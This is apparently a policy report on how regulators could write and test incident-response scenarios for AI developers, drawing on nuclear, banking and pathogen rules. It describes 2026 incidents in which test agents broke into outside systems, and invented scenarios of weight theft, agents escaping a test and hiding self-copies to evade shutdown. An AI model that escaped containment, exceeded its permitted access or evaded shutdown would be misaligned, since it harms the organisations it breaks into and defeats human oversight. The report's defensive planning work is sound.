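| Hugging Face | Possibly, as deception of the developer | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful, because it began in a test |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Doubtful, because the impact was low | Doubtful, because OpenAI calls the task an internal evaluation |
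| Anthropic's three | Probably not | Possibly, for the most serious | Doubtful, because all three began in tests |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the bill that deals most directly with models acting outside their developers' control. The US House of Representatives draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the Hugging Face breach and three days before it was announced, so its drafters are very unlikely to have had the breach in mind. The draft covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

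The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to look for flaws. The agents' activity at Hugging Face does not fit that definition because it was not in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which presumably doesn't require a controlled environment, since that is one of the features that distinguish red-teaming from structured testing in general. OpenAI could therefore argue that everything the agents did during ExploitGym, with its 898 set tasks, was structured testing, including their activity at Hugging Face.

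The opposing argument is that nobody had structured what happened on Hugging Face's computers. The company had not agreed to take part, and the test did not call for an attack on it. This reading fits the bill's purpose better, but OpenAI's is at least as close to the bill's wording.

The bill's revenue threshold is a second obstacle, because the research model that did most of the damage was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, played a smaller part in the breach.

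If the bill did apply, the breach would probably count as a "loss-of-control scenario", since the agents bypassed safety restrictions without permission. OpenAI would then have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after making the connection. It disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, so the deadline would have changed very little. The exemption matters more for the government's emergency powers, because if the breach was exempt, the Department of Homeland Security could not have used the bill to order OpenAI to shut the model down.

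Some exemption for testing is necessary. Developers try to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a law that made them report every instance they found would discourage them from looking. The exemption could end once a model broke into a system whose owner had not agreed to the test. This would still protect testing, and it would not have exempted any of the incidents described here.

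## What would a standard threat scenario for AI developers contain?

A useful scenario has to specify what staff know, what has already gone wrong and how much time they have. An instruction to plan for "loss of control" would not have been enough for OpenAI's on-call staff to decide whether to stop the test on 27 June.

### Eight fields

A scenario needs at least the eight fields in this table. A regulator could specify part of each field, and the developer would have to fill in the rest.

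| Field | What a regulator could fix | What the developer must fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | The first sign of trouble, with the day and hour | The system that would show it and the person who would see it |
| Attacker or model capability | A class of attacker, or a list of things the model can do | The models, accounts and employees that fit the description |
| Warning available | The number and age of earlier signs, and how staff treated them | The alarms in its own monitoring that would produce such signs |
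| Failed safeguards | The failures that the developer must assume | The safeguards that would still work |
| Time course | The delay before discovery, and what happens if nobody acts | The damage done in that time, given its own systems |
| Affected parties | The number and kind of victims, including one that is hard to reach | Names, contacts and customers who cannot do without the model |
| Response objectives | Maximum times, and a limit on disruption to legitimate users | The actions, and any stricter targets |
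| Evidence of success | The records that must exist afterwards | The tools that produce them |

The EPA divides the work on chemical accidents similarly, by fixing the assumptions that a company would be tempted to soften. For AI, those would probably be the assumptions about which safeguards fail and how long the incident goes undiscovered. Enbridge's worst case was misleading mainly because it assumed a very short delay. The right-hand column lists facts about the company that an official would have to ask for anyway.

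### RAND's attackers

A regulator describing a thief could start from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND that defines five classes of attacker and five matching levels of security. A system at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers in class 3 and below.

| Class and level | Attackers | Examples of defences added at this level |
|---|---|---|
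| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, qualified staff always available |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
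| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights kept on an isolated network, except those in use for customers |

The classes differ widely in resources. An operation in class 5 may involve 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND built the levels from interviews with more than 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, which range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic defences. It generally placed a defence against a particular method in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for classes 1 to 3 but feasible for class 4 or 5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never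 have considered them.

These classes could serve as a design basis threat for AI, like the one the NRC sets for nuclear plants. The regulator would choose a class and the developer would design defences to match. But RAND says its lists of defences are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5, so a regulator that required either level would be siding with some experts over others. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation.

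A response plan avoids part of this problem because its scenario assumes that somebody has already got through the defences. A regulator could therefore require defences against criminals and still make the developer plan for a theft by a foreign intelligence service, since the developer can decide whom it would call even if it couldn't prevent the theft.

RAND left planning for the aftermath of a theft outside its scope. Later work has mostly extended its framework to new kinds of protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes to the theft of research ideas, which can leak through a conversation as easily as through a network. It calls its levels "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts a US government catalogue to turn RAND's top level into 43 security controls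 for developers to meet by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the same level.

RAND's classes also cover only theft, so they do not describe a customer who misuses a model through its ordinary website or a model that breaks into other systems during a test.

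### Scenarios for loss of control and misuse

For those events, the existing scenarios mostly aim to help governments. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, wrote three for the US government:

- A model speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of it.
- A foreign state steals a powerful model's weights with the help of an insider.
- Users of a published model find a cheap way around its safeguards and can then get help with biological weapons.

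Each scenario starts with a plausible story about a threat, followed by questions about how officials would detect it, how they would respond and where the gaps are. The stories include details a checklist would leave out. In the first, worried employees want to alert the government but don't know whom to contact.

For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, drew 12 scenarios from 130 earlier works and arranged them by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to interrupt. The mildest group, "deviation", covers harm too small to count as a national-level event under US government criteria. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, though perhaps only with great effort. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. In June 2026 Apollo Research added a map of how using AI for AI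 research could lead to loss of control.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* covers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It divides the cases where control can be regained into adversarial incidents, in which a model deliberately works against human control, and accidental ones, such as many models interacting too quickly for anyone to intervene. An accidental incident should stop once the connection driving it is broken, so automatic circuit breakers suit it best. An adversarial model adapts to each measure, so the response has to escalate. The responses in the framework's three severity classes range from isolating one system to shutting down power grids and accepting catastrophic side effects. A developer could carry out little beyond the mildest class of response on its own.

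The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal would probably count as deviations on Apollo's scale, and they fall outside the other framework. That is understandable in work on catastrophes, but these are the incidents developers have had to handle. A team that can't find and stop an agent in somebody else's database is unlikely to do better against a more capable agent.

In each set, people must prepare before an incident and act early. In the first 48 hours of their loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt the model's development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts. In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if a system has already gained control of significant resources.

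They are much weaker on when to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which warning signs matter most. Apollo calls its own categories approximate, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* deliberately leaves out detection. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the model outgrows its developer's control over a few days to a few months, a range that is precise enough for a policy discussion but too vague for a drill.

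Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, come closer to a usable trigger. They call for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, in three cases: theft of weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They reason that a developer who sees a theft is unlikely to see what the thief does next, so waiting for confirmed harm will usually be too late. They also warn against thresholds that depend on legal terms, because staff can't easily test them under pressure. "Loss of developer control" could be just as hard to test unless the regulator ties it to something observable, such as a model accessing a network without permission.

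### A theft, written out

The following text is what a regulator might issue for a theft. All the numbers are invented.

> At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a routine check finds that a server with access to the weights of the developer's most capable model has been sending data to an unknown machine for 30 hours. A criminal group is stealing the weights with help from an employee authorized to use them. Four days earlier, staff noticed an odd login on that employee's account and dismissed it. The alarm for large transfers has failed, and the thieves have deleted the first day's logs. They will continue until they have all the weights. The developer must stop the transfer within one hour of the check and end the employee's access to every copy of the weights within two. It must notify the government within 12 hours and other frontier developers within 24, whether or not it knows how much the thieves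 have. Hospitals and emergency services that rely on the model must still have a working service. Afterwards, the developer must produce network records that show when the last data left, and a list of all known copies of the weights.

The developer now has to work out how much of the model the thieves would have by the time of the check. That depends on the model's size and how fast data can leave the building unnoticed. For weights that take up 2 terabytes, the answer varies widely with that speed.

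| Fastest transfer the thieves could make | Time to copy everything | Share copied after 30 hours | Time left at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 100% | None |
| 10 megabytes a second | 56 hours | 54% | 26 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5% | 22 days |

The regulator's single event creates quite different emergencies for the three developers. The company with the fastest connection lost its whole model on Thursday, the day before anyone could have found the first sign in the scenario, so its plan should concentrate on warning others. The company with the slowest connection can still protect almost all of its model. Both must meet the same deadlines. Given the calculation, the first company has a good reason to slow its connections before anything happens.

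RAND's experts disagreed about whether slow connections are practical. Some thought a limit on outgoing data would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work. A standard scenario does not need to settle this, because each developer can choose its own limit and then has to plan for the consequences.

The regulator could make the scenario harder by changing a single field so that the thief is a foreign intelligence service. The developer should then assume that the thief has other ways into the network. Ending one employee's access would not be enough, and staff might have to take the whole storage system offline and rebuild it.

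### An agent that leaves its test

The next example borrows from the incidents of 2026, again with invented numbers.

> At 6 p.m. on a Friday, an outside company emails the developer's public security address to report a break-in from the developer's network. The break-in came from a cybersecurity test in which 400 copies of an unreleased model have been running for 12 days with their usual safeguards switched off. The copies can find unknown software flaws, work without supervision and leave one another messages. Staff investigated two alarms during the test but let it continue. The barrier between the test and the internet has failed, and the copies have broken into three organisations, one of which lists no security contact. They will control a fourth organisation's main systems within 12 hours of the email's arrival. The developer must stop every copy within two hours of the email's arrival,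 speak to a person at each affected organisation within 12 hours and notify the government within 24. It must keep all records of what the copies did, and nobody may restart the test without approval from a senior manager outside the research team. Afterwards, the developer must show that the number of copies it stopped matches the number in the computing system's records.

The deadlines run from the email's arrival because a company controls how soon it reads its email. If nobody opened the mailbox until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours would have passed, about five times as long as the agents needed. So the developer has to decide who reads that mailbox at weekends and whether that person can wake someone with the authority to stop a test.

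Stopping every copy is a demanding objective, but a lower one would make little sense, because a team that stopped 396 of the 400 agents would leave four still at work on the fourth organisation. The requirement to compare the two counts has a practical purpose, since OpenAI shut down another version of its research model nine days after it began to contain the Hugging Face incident.

The scenario leaves open whether the agents resist being stopped. If they don't, the incident is easier to handle, and the developer can treat it as accidental. In a harder version, a few agents have hidden copies of themselves on outside machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that an adversarial system could leave dormant copies that restart once people relax containment. The evidence of success in the harder version would have to cover a longer period, perhaps 30 days of searches on the affected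 networks, and the developer would need those networks' owners to cooperate.

Both examples give the developer several unrelated problems at once. Every failure in the second example resembles one that occurred in 2026, although not all in the same incident, so the combination is less unfair than it might look. A regulator should still be careful about adding more, because staff have nothing to decide in a scenario where everything has failed.

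### If the developer publishes its weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. RAND sees no value in protecting particular copies once a model is public. The theft scenario therefore applies to these developers only before release, when a thief could get the model early or without its planned safeguards. After release, the regulator needs a scenario that starts with a different event.

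The third scenario by Wasil and colleagues supplies one. A developer publishes a model after tests suggest that its safeguards will hold, and within a few months somebody finds a cheap way to remove them. A standard version might state that 50,000 people have already downloaded the model and that instructions for removing the safeguards are spreading online. An objective to "stop the model" would be pointless. The regulator could instead require the developer to do the following:

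- withdraw the model from its own services and ask the main download sites to remove it within 24 hours
- tell the government what the model can do without its safeguards within 24 hours, so that officials can warn the likely targets
- give companies that make DNA to order enough information to recognise suspicious orders within three days
- suspend the release of any later model with the same weakness

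None of this recalls the 50,000 copies, so Wasil and colleagues put most of their effort into prevention. They suggest that the government might require a developer to show that the risk is acceptable before it releases the weights of a dangerous model. A regulator could use the scenario for that purpose too. If a developer could do very little in the scenario, both the developer and officials should know that before the release.

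Public weights change the internal test less, because the developer can still stop the 400 agents as long as they run on its own machines. But other people could run the same model with the same tools and get the same result. The developer would have to warn everyone who uses the model for similar work, and it might not know who they are. If the model is unreleased, as in the example, the developer also has to decide whether to publish it at all.

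### Letting the developer's claims define an incident

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that each developer write a "national security case" before it releases a frontier model. This is a safety case limited to threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case, so a regulator could avoid writing a list of events. The developer would have to report each incident within 24 hours of discovering it.

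In Ortega's example, a developer admits its model could help with a cyberattack but claims its safeguards are hard to bypass. It then discovers that someone has used the model to prepare deceptive emails to electricity grid employees. The claim no longer looks sound, so this is an incident, although no one has attacked the grid yet. The developer calls the government agency six hours later, and the agency warns the grid's operators. From day 20, the agency investigates with access to the model and the attacker's full record of use. It finds a new jailbreak and orders developers that had overlooked this kind of attack to add it to their own cases.

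The definition includes near misses, some of which current laws and bills do not clearly cover. For example, if a researcher reports a working way past a model's biology safeguards, the report weakens the claim that they are hard to bypass, even if no one has used the method. The definition also adapts to each model, so officials don't have to rewrite a list. And because the agency can order changes at every developer, a surprise at one company can lead to fixes for a gap they all share.

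But a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case beforehand and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He does not specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. Precise claims would make this easier to judge. One success in 500 attempts would not contradict a claim that a developer's filters stop at least 99 per cent of attacks in a named test, but it could lead to a dispute over whether the filters are "robust".

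The proposal also covers only publicly available models, so it would have excluded the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Ortega says that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use as well, and he leaves open-weight models to future research. More importantly for a response plan, the definition determines when the developer must report an incident, but not how quickly it must stop the model or which failures it should rehearse.

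### Naming events, as the pathogen rules do

US laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus, follow a simpler approach. Under 42 CFR 73.14, each laboratory must write an incident response plan based on a risk assessment of its site. The rule lists the events that the plan must cover, including theft, loss or release of a pathogen, inventory discrepancies, security breaches, severe weather, workplace violence, bomb threats, fires and power cuts.

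The laboratory writes the response to each event. The rule also lists topics for the plan, such as roles, contact details and coordination with local emergency services. The laboratory must review the plan and hold a drill or exercise at least once a year. It must also revise the plan as necessary after a drill or a real incident. As Ortega notes, federal inspectors can visit without warning to evaluate safety procedures and read records.

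Most of the events on this list are fairly ordinary, which is part of its value. A missing vial may be a clerical error or the first sign of a theft, and the laboratory needs a procedure before it knows which. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an unregistered copy of the weights. An AI list might also include a failure of the monitoring software, an agent on a network it has no permission to use, and a supplier that reports a break-in. Officials could write such a list in a few weeks, and it would go out of date slowly because it would contain no numbers and no technology likely to disappear soon.

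But the rule specifies none of the assumptions in the table of eight fields, so two laboratories can both plan for "theft" while one imagines a burglar and the other a trusted scientist with a key. That may be tolerable for laboratories, where an inspector can count the vials and try the doors. It is riskier for AI developers, because their most convenient assumption is that they would notice a theft quickly, which is much harder to check by inspection.

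A regulator could combine the approaches by naming a dozen events in a sentence each and writing out only the two or three most serious in full. Reports under Ortega's definition would then add events that nobody had thought to name.

### What to publish, and when to revise it

The regulator's part of a scenario can be mostly public because it describes failures rather than defences. A thief would learn little from reading that every developer must assume a 30-hour delay. The developer's answers are far more sensitive, since they reveal which alarms would still work and how fast data can leave. RAND's level 4 measures include classifying such details as sensitive. Officials would also need to keep secret anything that came from intelligence, as the NRC does with the number of attackers a nuclear plant must expect. AI developers may also need to keep their plans secret from their models. If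 a plan ended up in a model's training data, its details about where staff would look first might help the model avoid being shut down.

Publishing the regulator's part would also let outside researchers point out outdated assumptions. The pipeline companies' critics could not easily do this while TSA restricted access to its first set of measures.

Assumptions about AI will quickly go out of date. RAND scored what attackers could do in 2024 and expected its lists to need corrections. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since warned that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers who have few resources. A criminal group may become able to do what once required an intelligence agency, and a scenario that assumes it has only its 2024 skills would be too easy. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was published in March 2026 and updated by June.

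Each scenario should therefore expire, perhaps 12 months after publication, unless officials decide to keep it. A serious incident at any developer should prompt an earlier review. It would help to put the eight fields in the regulation and the numbers in an annex that officials can change without a full rulemaking. Developers would still need some notice, because a change in the assumed attacker might require new equipment.

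The list will be incomplete however often it is revised. RAND assumes that security experts don't yet know every method of attack, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A regulator that relied only on published incidents would therefore underestimate the strongest attackers.

One remedy is to leave a field blank. In the theft scenario, the regulator could remove the criminal group and the employee and state only that data is leaving and nobody knows how. Staff would then have to cut off the server first and look for the cause later, instead of starting by closing one account. This is closer to how US nuclear plants now prepare for a loss of power. Developers could use the same eight fields for any events they have to add themselves. If three companies submitted the same unexpected event, it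 would be a good candidate for next year's list.

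## How can anyone tell whether a plan would work?

A developer can fill in every field of a standard scenario and still fail when the event happens. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that some disaster plans, which he called "fantasy documents", do little except reassure the public that experts have the danger under control. Organisations write them for events that nobody has experience of handling, such as a nuclear war or a huge oil spill.

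### Fantasy documents

Clarke got the idea while studying oil spill plans in Alaska after the Exxon Valdez disaster. He gives the figures from one of them in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, written during BP's spill. Under the plan, of every 4,000 barrels spilled, 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 1,000, and another 1,000 would disperse. Crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 barrels that reached the shore, leaving 100. According to Clarke, nobody has ever recovered even 20 per cent of a spill on open water. The planners had based their assumptions on small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and the government had approved the plan.

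An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. OpenAI has shown that it can return to an older version of a chatbot, but that is little evidence that it could recover a model that had copied itself onto other people's machines.

In a review of Clarke's book, Guillén (2001) pointed out that Clarke wavers between two claims. One is that fantasy documents have no effect on an organisation's daily work. The other is that they add to the danger, because people who believe in the plan become less vigilant and put less effort into prevention. Guillén suspected the second was right. If so, a regulator that approves a bad plan may do more harm than one that never asks for a plan.

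The best reply to Clarke is that responding to a new kind of disaster involves many familiar steps. Engineers routinely revoke passwords, disconnect servers and phone victims, and a developer can practise these steps before it ever loses control of a model. Clarke accepts that planning can help, and Guillén notes that Clarke describes several disasters that realistic plans made less severe. Even an unrealistic plan contains claims that somebody can check. BP's figure for oil recovery would have been much harder to defend if the regulator had asked to see the ships at work.

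Reports written after a disaster need checking too. Birkland (2009) argued in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that they often serve mainly to prove that someone in authority has "done something". OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dealing with alarms may be an improvement, but so far the evidence is the company's own description.

### Four tests

There are four main ways to test a plan, and each tends to miss something that another would find.

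| Test | What the tester does | What it can expose | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reads the plan and asks for the evidence behind it | Missing steps, impossible figures, distant contractors | Whether staff would follow the plan |
| Table-top exercise | Tells decision-makers a story in stages and asks what they would do | Unclear authority, missing contacts, disputes over what counts as an emergency | Whether the equipment works and how long each step takes |
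| Unannounced drill | Starts part of the response without warning | Whether people answer, and how fast | Whether the defences hold against an opponent who adapts |
| Realistic attack | Sends skilled attackers against the real defences, within agreed limits | Weaknesses that nobody had listed | Any event the attackers don't attempt |

Some weaknesses take more thorough testing to find than others. A reviewer who looked at the security mailbox at Services Australia would have found a working address, but a harmless test email would have shown that staff might take a day and a half to read it. Test emails would not reveal whether a thief could copy a model's weights without setting off an alarm.

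### Banks that plan for their own failure

US banking regulators have long experience with document review. Under a law passed in 2010, the largest banks must write resolution plans, which explain how the bank could go through ordinary bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, review the plans.

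On 13 April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest domestic banks: Wells Fargo, State Street, JP Morgan Chase, Bank of America and Bank of New York Mellon (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). *Agencies’ Resolution Plan Feedback* (Ryan, Alix and colleagues, 2016) reported that all eight plans had deficiencies or shortcomings. The banks had until 1 October to explain how they had corrected the deficiencies.

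In December the agencies accepted the corrections from four of the five banks. They found that Wells Fargo's still fell short, and barred it from setting up new international banking businesses or buying non-bank companies until it fixed the remaining problems, which it did in 2017. This review was far better than the one Enbridge's pipeline plan received, because the agencies asked for specific changes and could impose a penalty.

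But even careful reviewers can disagree about the same document. The agencies could not reach a joint decision on the plans of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to Grosshandler, Krimminger and colleagues (2016), in *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans*. None of the eight banks has gone bankrupt since, so nobody knows whether the plans that passed would work.

### One recession for every bank

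The regulator writes the scenario for bank stress tests. Each year the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10 per cent and house prices fell by about a third. Banks supply data on their loans and investments, which the Federal Reserve runs through its own models. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. A bank can't improve its result by assuming a milder recession, and outsiders can compare the banks.

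Banks adjust their behavior to stress tests, however. *An Examination of Bank Behavior Around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks improved their capital ratios more than other banks in the quarter when a test began, then reversed the improvement. Test results can also become predictable, which gives banks less reason to look for new risks. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated.

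The Federal Reserve has since moved towards more openness and stability. In April 2025 it proposed averaging each bank's results over two years so that capital requirements would change less from year to year. In October 2025 it proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on them and on each year's scenarios. In February 2026 it kept the existing capital buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments. Outsiders can find errors in a published model, but banks can also use it to choose assets that happen to do well in the test. An AI regulator could publish the kind of event and the scoring method but keep the date and some of the numbers secret.

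A shared scenario can also miss the next crisis. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a sharp rise in interest rates. It was not yet subject to the stress test, but the test might not have helped, because the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed very low short-term rates.

The larger limitation for incident response is that a stress test measures whether a bank has enough capital without requiring anyone there to respond to anything. An AI developer could similarly calculate how much of its model a thief could copy in 30 hours. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether anyone would answer a call reporting the theft.

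### Officials around a table

Decisions under pressure are easier to study in a table-top exercise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 per session, played cabinet ministers.

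In the first of two rounds, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. In the second round, a rival published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

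Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not assess the model independently, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. They found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence.

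Some of these problems occurred in Australia a few months later, when officials learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told them. But the exercises tested governments, not developers' plans, and no engineer had to find or stop a model. The findings come from discussion, so they also don't show how long any step would have taken.

A developer could run the same exercise with its own managers in an afternoon. It would learn most by inviting the on-call engineer as well as the executives, and by asking each person to open the contact list instead of saying they would call somebody.

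### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC has staged mock attacks on US nuclear plants since 1991. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how they worked in 2025:

1. Inspectors walk around the site, study its defences and talk through possible attacks using a model of the plant.
2. With support from US Special Operations Command, they design attacks aimed at the weaknesses they expect to find.
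3. A mock adversary force carries out the attacks, using electronic equipment to simulate gunfire. One group of guards takes part while another continues to protect the plant.
4. The attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

The NRC visited each plant once every three years. In 2025 it completed 33 exercises, including some at a nuclear fuel facility. It rated 30 of them effective, one marginal and two ineffective.

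The early results were much worse. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) examined reports on 80 tests from 1991 to 2001. Plants had up to 12 months' notice, and many used it to train guards or add barriers. In 45 of the tests, the plant had strengthened its defences beyond its approved plan, and in 22 per cent of those it failed to stop the attackers at least once. The failure rate was 54 per cent in the 35 tests recorded as using only the planned defences.

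The true gap may have been wider. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 tests used more guards than the plant's plan required, and that the reports often did not mention this. So some plants in the second group probably lost even with extra guards.

A plant could send the extra guards home after the test, because the NRC could hold it only to its approved plan. The banks that improved their capital ratios for a quarter did much the same. The Department of Energy, which tests its own nuclear sites, solved this problem by requiring them to keep such improvements permanently and sending inspectors back to check.

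Critics had other reasons to doubt the tests. The attackers were often off-duty guards or plant managers, some of whom had an interest in losing, and they generally carried rubber guns. The NRC also never tested the full design basis threat. The official in charge told GAO that doing so would have produced too many defeats and might have ended the programme. The NRC replied that GAO had mischaracterised its inspections and overlooked major security improvements since September 2001.

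The fear of cancellation was reasonable. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recounts that the NRC shut down the programme in 1998 under industry pressure, after 27 of the 57 plants tested had failed. It reversed the decision after dissenting staff went to the press. Lyman has campaigned on nuclear security for decades and is hardly neutral, but GAO's interview with the official supports his view that embarrassing results put the test at risk.

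By 2006 the NRC had introduced laser equipment, attackers trained in military tactics and more frequent tests. GAO found the programme much better but still somewhat artificial. At one site, an employee's gestures during a safety check may have revealed that evening's targets. The exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so they didn't test the inner defences of plants with strong outer ones.

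At one plant GAO observed, mock attackers reached their targets in two of three exercises, although problems with the equipment and the referees left it unclear whether the guards had "killed" them first. The company said it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant then passed a second test. A review of the plant's documents might have missed the problem, since GAO thought its defences looked impressive.

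The attackers' independence has been a recurring problem. An inquiry at the NRC examined complaints about Wackenhut, a security company that was involved in the mock attacks and also supplied guards to about half of US nuclear plants. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* says the agency requires a clear separation between the attackers and the plant's guards.

The NRC is now handing much of the work to the plants. Under the decision in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), companies will have a bigger role in designing the attacks and will run the exercises themselves after 2028. The agency will stop rating the outcomes. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told the American Nuclear Society that plants know their facilities better than the agency does, which should make the attacks more realistic, and that people learn more when they aren't worrying about who won. The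 NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the revised security inspections as a whole will need about half the previous resources.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* describes a plant-run test as a "stage-managed event". Groom has a point about learning, and a plant's own engineers can suggest attacks that an outsider would miss. But the plant that spent $37 million did so after a result it could not ignore. The commissioners have told staff to respond promptly if performance declines significantly, but such a decline will be harder to notice without ratings to compare.

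### Who could test an AI developer?

Testing an AI developer's plan involves choosing an event, carrying it out and judging the result. The developer has to help, because an outsider who doesn't know its systems could cause a real outage, but it should not do all three tasks itself.

**Auditors** are best at checking records. They can establish whether a drill took place, who attended and whether the company made the changes it promised. Most could not design a convincing mock theft of model weights. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would need more technical skill, but they could still lose their independence if most of their income came from the same few developers. A firm that builds a developer's test environments or sells it security software should not also judge its response, for the same reason that Wackenhut was a poor choice of attacker.

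**Embedded evaluators** work inside the company for long periods. On 12 September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could learn which alarms staff ignore and notice if the person named in a plan has left the company.

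Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* is a fictional account of how this might work under a future law. A federal team of 10 to 12 people works inside an AI developer, much as Federal Reserve supervisors work inside the largest banks. The team can see test results and records of who raised a problem with whom. When a type of evaluation that used to take six weeks takes only two, the lead examiner knows to ask why. The story is an advocacy group's illustration, not evidence, and it doesn't include a drill of the company's incident response.

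Bank supervision suggests that evaluators need more than access. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Evaluators who find that nobody answers the emergency telephone need a way to make the company fix the problem and someone outside the company to report to.

Under the voluntary White House accord, companies arrange their own checks. Six companies, including Nvidia and xAI, signed it on 29 September. It provides for auditors and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". These are steps towards supervision, but they don't show that anyone has tested a response plan. An auditor could satisfy the accord by reading documents, and an embedded evaluator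 could spend all day testing models, without either of them testing a response plan.

Government institutes have an advantage in simulating realistic attacks because they can draw on secret intelligence about what foreign agencies can do. They also have no commercial reason to please the developer. But the government is part of the response too, and in Australia its delay added nine days. A drill should therefore include the government's mailbox, and someone outside the institute should judge how officials did.

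These testers could work together. A government institute could choose the incident to simulate, an outside security team could carry it out, and embedded evaluators could watch how staff responded. An auditor could return months later to check whether the developer had fixed the problems they found. To simulate the theft of a model, the security team could try to copy a file of random numbers as large as the real model, so that success would do no harm. To simulate an escaped agent, they could use a simple program that contacts servers the testers own. As at nuclear plants, a second team would have to remain on duty for real incidents.

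### What to measure

A tester should record times and counts as well as a verdict of "effective", because the verdict alone leaves out a good deal. The examples below come from the incidents of 2026.

| Measure | How to count it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first unauthorised act until staff know about it | Up to 54 days for the Medicare breach |
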